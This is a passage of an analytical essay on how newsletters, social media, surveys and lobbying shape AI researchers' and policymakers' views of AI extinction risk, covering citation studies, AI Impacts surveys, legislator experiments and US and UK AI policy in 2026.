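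These writers do publish a great deal of disagreement. Brundage questioned Ball publicly about his scheme in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. Leicht argued in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that it had limitations for transformative AI and in its use of liability. Another reader commented under Ball's essay that complete protection from lawsuits went too far, because the threat of being sued makes companies think about dangers that no standard covers. Ball's longer paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), limited the protection to harm from customers' misuse of a model. This change met part of the critics' objection, though nothing establishes that they caused it.

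Insiders also show Amodei little deference. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his January essay, one participant complained that Amodei had dismissed a carefully argued conclusion about dangerous AI as a "hidden assumption". Factual mistakes can also be corrected quickly. Mowshowitz reproduced a chart by the researcher Thomas Kwa showing the length of tasks AI can complete in different fields. Kwa thanked another researcher when he corrected an error that had inflated the figure for understanding video 60-fold.

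Corrections like Kwa's are a good defence against the charge that insiders repeat one another's mistakes, but they are less useful against an assumption that everyone in the group shares. Leicht, for instance, agreed with Ball's overall vision and argued about where it would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the group on the more basic question of how fast AI will transform society, so their criticism is a better test of whether the group listens to outsiders. Agreement between people who seldom agree is also more informative. Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*, a reposted press release, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among scholars with varying views who supported the early version of SB 813. But the bill's supporters gathered those signatures and had no reason to list the scholars who declined.

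### The essays nobody traced

All four cases start from a known result, such as a vice president's remark or a signed law, and work backwards to an essay. This makes essays look more influential than they are, because reporters ask which essay a famous politician has read, but hardly anyone records the hundreds he ignored. Ball's proposal for private certifiers is worth tracing because a bill followed, but nobody has written the history of another idea in the same essay, contracts that software would generate and enforce.

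Some apparent successes will be coincidences. Suppose newsletter writers publish 1,000 policy proposals in a year and no official reads any of them. If each proposal has a 1% chance of resembling a later law anyway, about ten will look like successes. Coincidence is most likely for broad ideas, such as outside audits, which many people recommend at once. Close wording, as in McNerney's press release, makes coincidence much less likely but doesn't show who had the idea first.

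To count fairly how often newsletter proposals are taken up, researchers would have to list every specific proposal that a few newsletters publish over six months, before anyone knows which will succeed, and check two years later which had appeared in bills, orders or company policies. For comparison, they would need similar proposals that appeared only in think-tank reports or committee testimony. If those were taken up just as often, officials were probably drawing on a wider policy debate, and the newsletters added little.

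## What shapes the views of AI researchers

AI researchers publish thousands of papers a year at their main conferences, far more than anyone could read. To choose among them, some rely on a few X accounts that post links to new papers every day. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *Tweets to Citations*, measured whether researchers cited papers shared by two of these accounts more often than similar papers.

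### Posts on X and citations

The accounts belong to AK, who posts as @_akhaliq, and Aran Komatsuzaki. Weissburg and colleagues looked for people with a large audience who regularly posted new preprints (papers put online, often months before formal publication) and did not mainly promote themselves. Only these two qualified. Their posts ran from December 2018 to October 2023, and they shared half of the papers within a day of their going online.

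Comparing these papers with the average AI paper would be unfair, since AK may simply prefer famous authors or fashionable topics. Weissburg and colleagues therefore paired each shared paper with another from the same year and the same conference or journal, with a similar number of authors and similar citation records for those authors. From the remaining candidates, they used software to pick one whose title and abstract were close in meaning to the shared paper's. This produced 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki.

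The median paper that AK shared had 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers, or 1.7 times as many. For Komatsuzaki, the figures were 31 and 12, or 2.6 times as many. The "2-3 times" in the study's summary therefore overstates the ratio for AK.

Matching can balance only recorded features. One published pair matches a Microsoft paper on scheduling AI work across a worldwide network of computers with a paper on a platform for machine learning on tiny devices. Both concern AI infrastructure, but the first might have attracted more citations even if nobody had posted it. AK and Komatsuzaki could also notice qualities that the software could not measure, such as a surprising result or a method that others would want to copy. If they are good at spotting such papers, some of the extra citations reflect their judgement rather than their influence.

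Weissburg and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the scores that conference reviewers gave to shared papers and their matches. The scores did not differ significantly, but they were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs (13%). Reviewers may also reward careful work more than exciting work.

The scores served a second purpose. Before any correction, sharing went with a 19-point higher chance that a paper would be in the more-cited half, and a 9-point higher chance that it would be in the top tenth. A post on X should not change a reviewer's score, so if shared papers score higher, the papers themselves must differ. Weissburg and colleagues subtracted the gap in scores from the gap in citations:

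**estimated effect = gap in citations − gap in review scores**

The estimates shrank but remained statistically significant. The subtraction works only if the hidden differences affect scores and citations equally. It removes too little if researchers cite exciting papers more often but reviewers don't score them higher, and too much if reviewers had seen the posts and scored those papers higher as a result.

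Randomised trials avoid this problem. Weissburg and colleagues cite two, by Tonia and colleagues (2016) and Branch and colleagues (2023), that found no significant increase in citations from promoting papers on social media. They reply that AI researchers use X much more than researchers in other fields, and that the two accounts have far more followers than those in earlier studies. Both points are reasonable, but a trial in AI would be better evidence. AK could list papers he was unsure about and toss a coin to decide whether to share each one.

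The posts probably have some effect on which papers AI researchers notice. This does not show that they change what researchers believe, because people also cite papers they disagree with. The study did not look at papers on AI risk separately, and its data are now three years old.

### What researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from answers given in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

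One question was how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Because the question includes disempowerment, a researcher who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines should count that outcome too.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
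| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Average chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines are 50% likely to outdo people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Would prefer much slower progress | 5% | 9% |

The average, which rose by about two points, gives a better idea of the change than the median, which doubled. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

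In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers put the chance of doom at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

The 2023 survey had a 10% response rate, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. A reader raised this objection under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary by the head of AI Impacts. In the journal article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could identify, but the opinions of people who never answered remain unknown. If researchers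 who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would still be 34%, instead of 51%.

The exact wording seems to matter less. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction and similar outcomes in four ways, and its *FAQ* gives a median answer of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But when a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers asked for their main concern and let them write anything, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, such as faked videos, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Like the voters in The Argument's poll, many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously but don't consider it their main concern.

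These answers predate *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the events of summer 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly four in ten wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, puts the share who wanted to slow or stop at more than half. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so comparing its figures with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024 can't show whether researchers changed their minds after the Hugging Face break-in or Coxon's thread.

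### Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether experts who know little about safety research are also less concerned about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. They rated how well they knew four ideas in safety research, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". They also rated how far they agreed with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

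One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. It is a central step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Among the experts, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew it a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's summary incorrectly states that only 21% had heard of it.

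The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40.

Field also found that 15% of people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term, so the 15% is roughly four people.

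A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Field recruited most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where he carried out the project, and the averages he reports for them are consistent with a group of only seven. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on the statement that others overstate the risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. If they rated their familiarity two steps higher than everyone else did, they alone could account for more than half of the correlation. Repeating the calculation without them would be an easy way to check this.

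Field measured agreement with statements and did not ask anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him as showing that experts' estimates differ partly because of their "varying exposure" to safety arguments. This misstates what he measured and treats a correlation as a cause. Field wrote only that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" than from disagreement.

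### Persuasion or interest

His explanation is that researchers who learn the arguments come to find them convincing. But worry could also lead to knowledge of the arguments, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk. A researcher who finds the first essay silly will probably stop reading before learning about concepts such as instrumental convergence. If this is the main reason for the correlation, teaching the arguments to more researchers might persuade few of them.

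The Harvard event with Nate Soares illustrates how strong this sorting can be. Kestin and Soares took their question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that other differences contributed to the gap, because they asked people to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, they offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. These differences are still unlikely to explain a gap of about 45 points, and the event moved the average by only 6 points.

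Where researchers work may influence both how familiar they are with AI risk and how much it concerns them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff hear more talk about risk and can use systems before anyone outside, so they may worry because of what they have seen, regardless of what they have read. AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few of them, because it draws on conferences where the companies now publish less.

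Field tried to test persuasion directly by randomly assigning participants one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the statements again afterwards, and their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The warnings may still have had an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and with groups that small, Field could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines shifted the American public's responses by less than a third of a point, and Field would have missed an effect of that size on researchers.

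The written comments suggest why specialists might be hard to persuade. One participant complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually be smaller than the shortest length in physics. Zaller's theory predicts this resistance from people who know enough to argue back. Field's participants found Russell's passage the most plausible, perhaps because he wrote a leading textbook on AI, but the passages also differed in many other ways.

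A longer trial could randomly assign researchers to two groups and give each a month's reading. One group would get essays and interviews on extinction risk, the other would get equally demanding material on a different subject, and both would answer questions again months later. The organisers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points. At a 10% response rate, they would have to invite about 5,000 researchers.

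A panel study would be cheaper and could track what researchers choose to read. If researchers who were equally worried about AI risk in January differed by June according to what they had read in between, that would suggest the reading changed their views. If worry in January predicted who started reading later, that would suggest the material attracts people who are already interested. Something else, such as a new job at a frontier laboratory, could still affect both what researchers read and how worried they are.

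*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute already surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month about AI's future capabilities and effects. The institute questions the general public too. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave AI an even chance of reliably completing eight-hour software tasks by 2030. To tell whether podcasts, newsletters and forums persuade panel members or attract those already interested, the panel would also need to ask regularly which ones members had used since the previous round.

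Field's results don't show whether a person learned about instrumental convergence on LessWrong or in a lecture. Field reports that Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, found that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. A conference paper might therefore reach some researchers whom a long forum essay would put off. But Gates's finding is about what people like to read, and AI Impacts' poll of the public found that readers can like an argument without changing their estimates.

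### Routes into safety research

A channel that persuaded very few researchers could still matter if some of them changed careers. This is most likely to happen on LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum, because people who work on AI safety post there and newcomers can reply to them. The evidence that such channels recruit researchers is largely personal accounts, such as those of the few people in Abramovitch's informal survey who credited Robert Miles's videos.

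Other testimony explains what people did with their beliefs more than where the beliefs came from. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with 12 current and former laboratory employees, which the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced that risk. Jeffrey Ladish had similar fears but left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, with too many people from safety teams.

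Asking safety researchers how they entered the field also leaves out people who read the same material and did something else. Suppose 60% of the researchers had read LessWrong before their first safety job. If 60% of comparable programmers who never took up safety work had also read it, the figure would not show that LessWrong drew people into the field. Some readers may even decide to build powerful AI themselves, as Altman's remark about Yudkowsky and the founding of OpenAI suggests.

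A career survey could learn more by including people who did not enter the field. A safety fellowship could ask all its applicants, including those it rejected, when they first read the forums and when they first considered safety work. It could also ask machine-learning students who never applied the same questions. Dates from old accounts and emails would be more reliable than memory. If most applicants had started reading only after deciding to apply, the forums would look more like professional reading for people already entering the field.

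## What policymakers say and do with media and public opinion

Politicians, like AI researchers, may read about AI risk because it already worries them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which emails to send them.

### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story described the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly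 arrested because of facial recognition software.

Every email also invited the legislator to an online seminar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the seminar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

Those are relative increases. If 10% of the control group had engaged, the other two figures would be 12.8% and 13.4%. With groups of equal size, the 0.6-point gap between stories and expert information would be well within the margin of error of about 2 points. Stories therefore did about as well as expert information, with no evidence that they did better. The ethical emails also did as well as the economic ones in both parties.

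The control email is a weak point in the design because it linked to an organisation's website. A story about a wrongful arrest is more interesting to click on, which may explain some of the extra engagement.

The experiment also measured attention, the first step in agenda-setting, rather than votes. An aide may have opened the link, or a legislator may have wanted to know what the other side was saying. A legislator moved by the story would still need a bill, a committee willing to hear it and a majority. None of the emails concerned extinction.

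*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff's own later account, adds that offices in states without AI laws were more likely to engage. That fits the idea that media matter most to politicians without a settled position. But legislatures with more staff and money also engaged much more, so the emails tended to miss the legislators with the fewest other sources of advice.

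### What officials tell surveys

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed up the email experiment by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI in December 2021. Only 129 offices replied, less than 2%, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Respondents in both parties broadly supported AI policy, including some kinds of regulation that might have been expected to divide them.

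Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. The margin of error on that change is about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans did. Of the officials surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed about AI.

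The survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of its news coverage or the warnings that followed. An official who had used a chatbot to draft a speech might want rules because of that experience rather than anything she heard on a podcast. Local officials also decide whether the police may use facial recognition and whether a company may build a data centre, but not how OpenAI trains a model, so their support for regulation may mostly concern local matters.

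None of these surveys covered members of Congress. The closest evidence on whom legislators follow is CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which summarises a multi-state study by a New York University research centre. State lawmakers' agendas responded to both national politicians and people in their own state, and more strongly to politically engaged party supporters than to other residents. If the same pattern holds for AI, a few thousand committed activists could influence a legislature's agenda more than a much larger number of mildly worried voters.

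### Where politicians look for public opinion

*How politicians learn about public opinion* (Walgrave and Soontjens, 2023) uses a 2018 survey of national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The 775 politicians who gave complete answers ranked eight sources by how useful they were for finding out what voters want. In the table, a source would score 8 if everyone ranked it first and 1 if everyone ranked it last.

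| Source | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct contact with citizens | 6.34 |
| Traditional news media | 5.71 |
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 5.06 |
| Social movements and interest groups | 4.96 |
| Messages on social media | 3.90 |
| Polls by other organisations | 3.76 |
| Polls by the politician's own party | 3.70 |
| Talking to journalists | 2.56 |

Politicians value conversations with citizens much more than polls, although polls usually sample the public far better. Walgrave and Soontjens suggest that politicians can learn from conversations how strongly people feel and why, which a percentage does not show. On many issues, there is also no poll to consult.

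Despite social media's low score, a post on X can reach politicians through higher-scoring sources. Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread on X, and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it the same evening. A senator who never opens X could have read about it there or heard about it from a worried constituent. People also tend to underestimate what influences them, and politicians have some reason to tell researchers that they listen to ordinary people.

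### How well politicians judge their voters

In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) compared what American politicians thought their constituents wanted with estimates from large opinion surveys. They collected 3,765 surveys on nine issues from politicians in 2012 and 2014, most of them state legislators or candidates. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. On gun control the error exceeded 20 percentage points. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one.

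These politicians were good at telling more conservative districts from less conservative ones, but they placed nearly all of them too far to the right. Suppose support for a policy is 40% in one district and 60% in another, and the two representatives guess 25% and 45%. Both know roughly how their districts compare, but the second wrongly believes that most of her voters oppose the policy.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that the cause was which constituents contact politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. Conservative groups had encouraged such contact. One Tea Party group advised its members to pack a congressman's public meeting so that he would feel most people opposed Barack Obama's programme.

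That gap in contact is too small to explain the largest errors. In a district with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, it would make Republicans 58% of those who got in touch. A politician who treated those contacts as a poll would be wrong by 8 points, not 20. Republican politicians heard even more disproportionately from Republican voters, but Democratic politicians erred too.

Research abroad raises further doubts about this explanation. In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. Yet conservative citizens in those countries were mostly no more likely than liberal ones to contact a politician, except about pensions. Pilet and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including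 business lobbying, the greater attention politicians pay to richer citizens, and conservative voices on social media, but they didn't test any of them. The bias also isn't universal, since Canadian and German politicians underestimated how conservative the public was on immigration.

Some of the error may come from politicians. *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a Niskanen Center podcast, reports Alexander Furnas's finding that unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimate how much the public agrees with them. This suggests that a White House adviser who thinks talk of extinction is silly would tend to believe that most voters think so too.

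Researchers dispute whether better information would change anything. The same podcast discusses Adam Thal's finding that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial troubles, and that correcting them does not change their opinions. Broockman and Skovron, however, cite field experiments in which a few dozen constituent phone calls, or a single district poll, changed how legislators voted. The two findings are compatible, because a politician whose view of poverty survives new facts about it can still change his vote when he learns what his voters want.

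### When an online audience stands in for the voters

All of this matters for AI because a politician who wants to know what the public thinks about it can easily mistake the people she hears from for the people she represents. If a share *p* of voters hold a view, and they are *r* times as likely as everyone else to write in, their share of the messages is

**p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)**

In September's Quinnipiac poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. If those people were five times as likely as others to write to Congress, they would send 68% of the messages, and a senator would think a minority position had overwhelming support. Accelerationists could benefit from the same distortion. Build American AI would gain most from its list of 500,000 supposed supporters if legislators took them for a cross-section of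 the country.

Online reactions are an even worse sample of a district's opinion than letters from constituents. A view count on X, for example, includes views by foreigners and automated accounts.

Broockman and Skovron's findings do not establish that politicians underestimate support for AI safeguards. Their surveys did not cover AI, and the issue does not divide neatly into a liberal and a conservative side. Steve Bannon wants compulsory testing of advanced models, while David Sacks, who served the same president, fought even a long voluntary review. No one has yet tested whether Congress misreads the public on AI, so any claim that it does is a guess. A researcher could test this by asking members of Congress what share of their voters want compulsory testing, then comparing each answer with an estimate for the district.

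### Words and rules in the autumn of 2026

After Coxon resigned, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, while President Trump dismissed fears of extinction. Policymakers made far more statements than rules that a court could enforce.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

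| Step in 2026 | What it obliges AI companies to do |
|---|---|
| Trump's order on reviewing new models, June | Nothing, since companies choose whether to take part |
| California's SB 813, signed 9 September | Nothing, since companies choose whether to seek an assessment |
| Calls for action in Congress, September | Nothing unless a bill becomes law |
| White House accord, 29 September | Keep a promise that no court can enforce |

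The accord may still do some good. An auditor with real access could find a problem, and a company that promised an audit in front of the president would be embarrassed to refuse one. But executives had been endorsing outside evaluators since Dario Amodei's essay earlier that month, so they may have agreed only to what they were already willing to do. The first auditors' reports, if the companies publish them, will be better evidence of the accord's effect than the ceremony was.

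Some states had gone further, but not in response to that September's warnings, since their legislators had finished the work long before Coxon posted anything. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores helped to write, takes effect in January 2027 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California passed a similar law, SB 53, in 2025.

### Why majorities produced little federal law

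Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI under human control, but the lack of federal law is perhaps less surprising than it seems. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, and cited earlier studies in which specific policies matched majority opinion only about half the time. Eight weeks is also very little time for Congress to act, particularly around an election.

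Low salience is one explanation, since only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. The Loop's *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?* points out that representatives who know which issues matter most to voters can tell when defying a majority is risky. A senator could reasonably conclude that defying the majority on AI was fairly safe.

Low salience can't be the whole explanation for inaction, though, because state legislatures have acted, and their voters care no more about AI than anyone else's. California's senators passed SB 813 by 37 votes to none. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to let states continue regulating AI, even though few voters ranked the issue highly. Low salience lets politicians ignore a majority, but it can also let them do what a majority wants with little opposition, depending on who else is pressing them.

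Party politics is another possible explanation. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and their president disliked regulation. A bill he vetoed would have needed two-thirds of each house to become law. Republican voters are also less alarmed about AI than Democrats, although majorities in both parties favour safeguards.

Jacobson and colleagues studied how such divisions begin. They surveyed legislators and traced laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022, when AI was not yet identified with either party. Supporters could therefore choose how to present a bill, for example as a matter of insurance pricing instead of racial justice, to avoid an old quarrel. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. It became harder as people tied AI to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, as lobbyists coordinated, and as legislators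 moved from study groups to rules with penalties. A study of enacted laws can show how bills succeeded but offers little evidence of why others failed.

Party does not fully explain state policy on AI. California and New York have Democratic legislatures, but Idaho's is Republican, and Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor, supports state regulation of AI. At the federal level, the president matters more than party. Even Trump's Treasury secretary and chief of staff could not get government reviews of new AI models until he agreed.

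Industry opposition left the clearest signs of influence. Trump's June order gave the government a shorter review period after technology leaders objected to the draft, and he did not agree to a national standards body that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang opposed. Both cases fit the explanation that companies decide how much regulation they will accept.

The companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured voluntary vetting, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Developers did not always win, either. California's legislature removed the protection against lawsuits in the first version of SB 813, which would have benefited developers most. Companies that want one federal law often want it to override state laws, which many supporters of safeguards refuse to accept. A majority in Congress could therefore favour "national rules" and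 still fail to agree on a bill.

The most likely account combines these explanations. The president's opposition was the immediate obstacle, and some of the industry's richest men encouraged it. Because the issue had low salience, neither he nor his party expected it to do them much political harm. Low salience probably mattered least on its own, since some state bills passed easily.

The next Congress will provide a better test, because Democrats won control of it in November. If partisan control of Congress was the main obstacle, Congress should pass a bill with compulsory safeguards in 2027, though Trump can veto it. If Democratic leaders never bring one to a vote, low salience or industry pressure will look more important. If a bill passes without the provisions that companies dislike most, that will be evidence of industry pressure.

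### Britain, where campaigners went to the MPs

Britain lacks two of the American obstacles. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its own bills, and the law limits what parties and candidates may spend on elections, so a group like Leading the Future could not spend tens of millions of dollars on a campaign. Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the party then won a large majority.

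British campaigners also took their case directly to Parliament, with almost no media involved, rather than waiting for public opinion to reach it. ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence, asked for meetings with individual MPs and peers, explained the risk of extinction and invited them to sign a statement calling for binding rules. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025, which suggests that many politicians will take the argument seriously when someone makes it to them in person.

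Yet by September 2026 the government's published plans still included no bill on the most powerful models. A backbench MP risks very little by signing, and fewer than a tenth of the members of the two houses signed. The signatories may also have been the members who were most worried before the meeting, since ControlAI did not choose at random whom to persuade. Ministers had reasons to wait, including a wish for American investment and reluctance to act before Washington did.

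Britain's inaction makes it harder to blame American inaction entirely on super PACs or a Republican president. It is more consistent with AI being a low priority for voters, because a government can postpone a promise if few voters will punish it for breaking it. ControlAI could also gather firmer evidence than a list of signatures by randomly choosing half of a group of MPs to brief first, then comparing the two halves' parliamentary questions, amendments and votes on AI over the following year.
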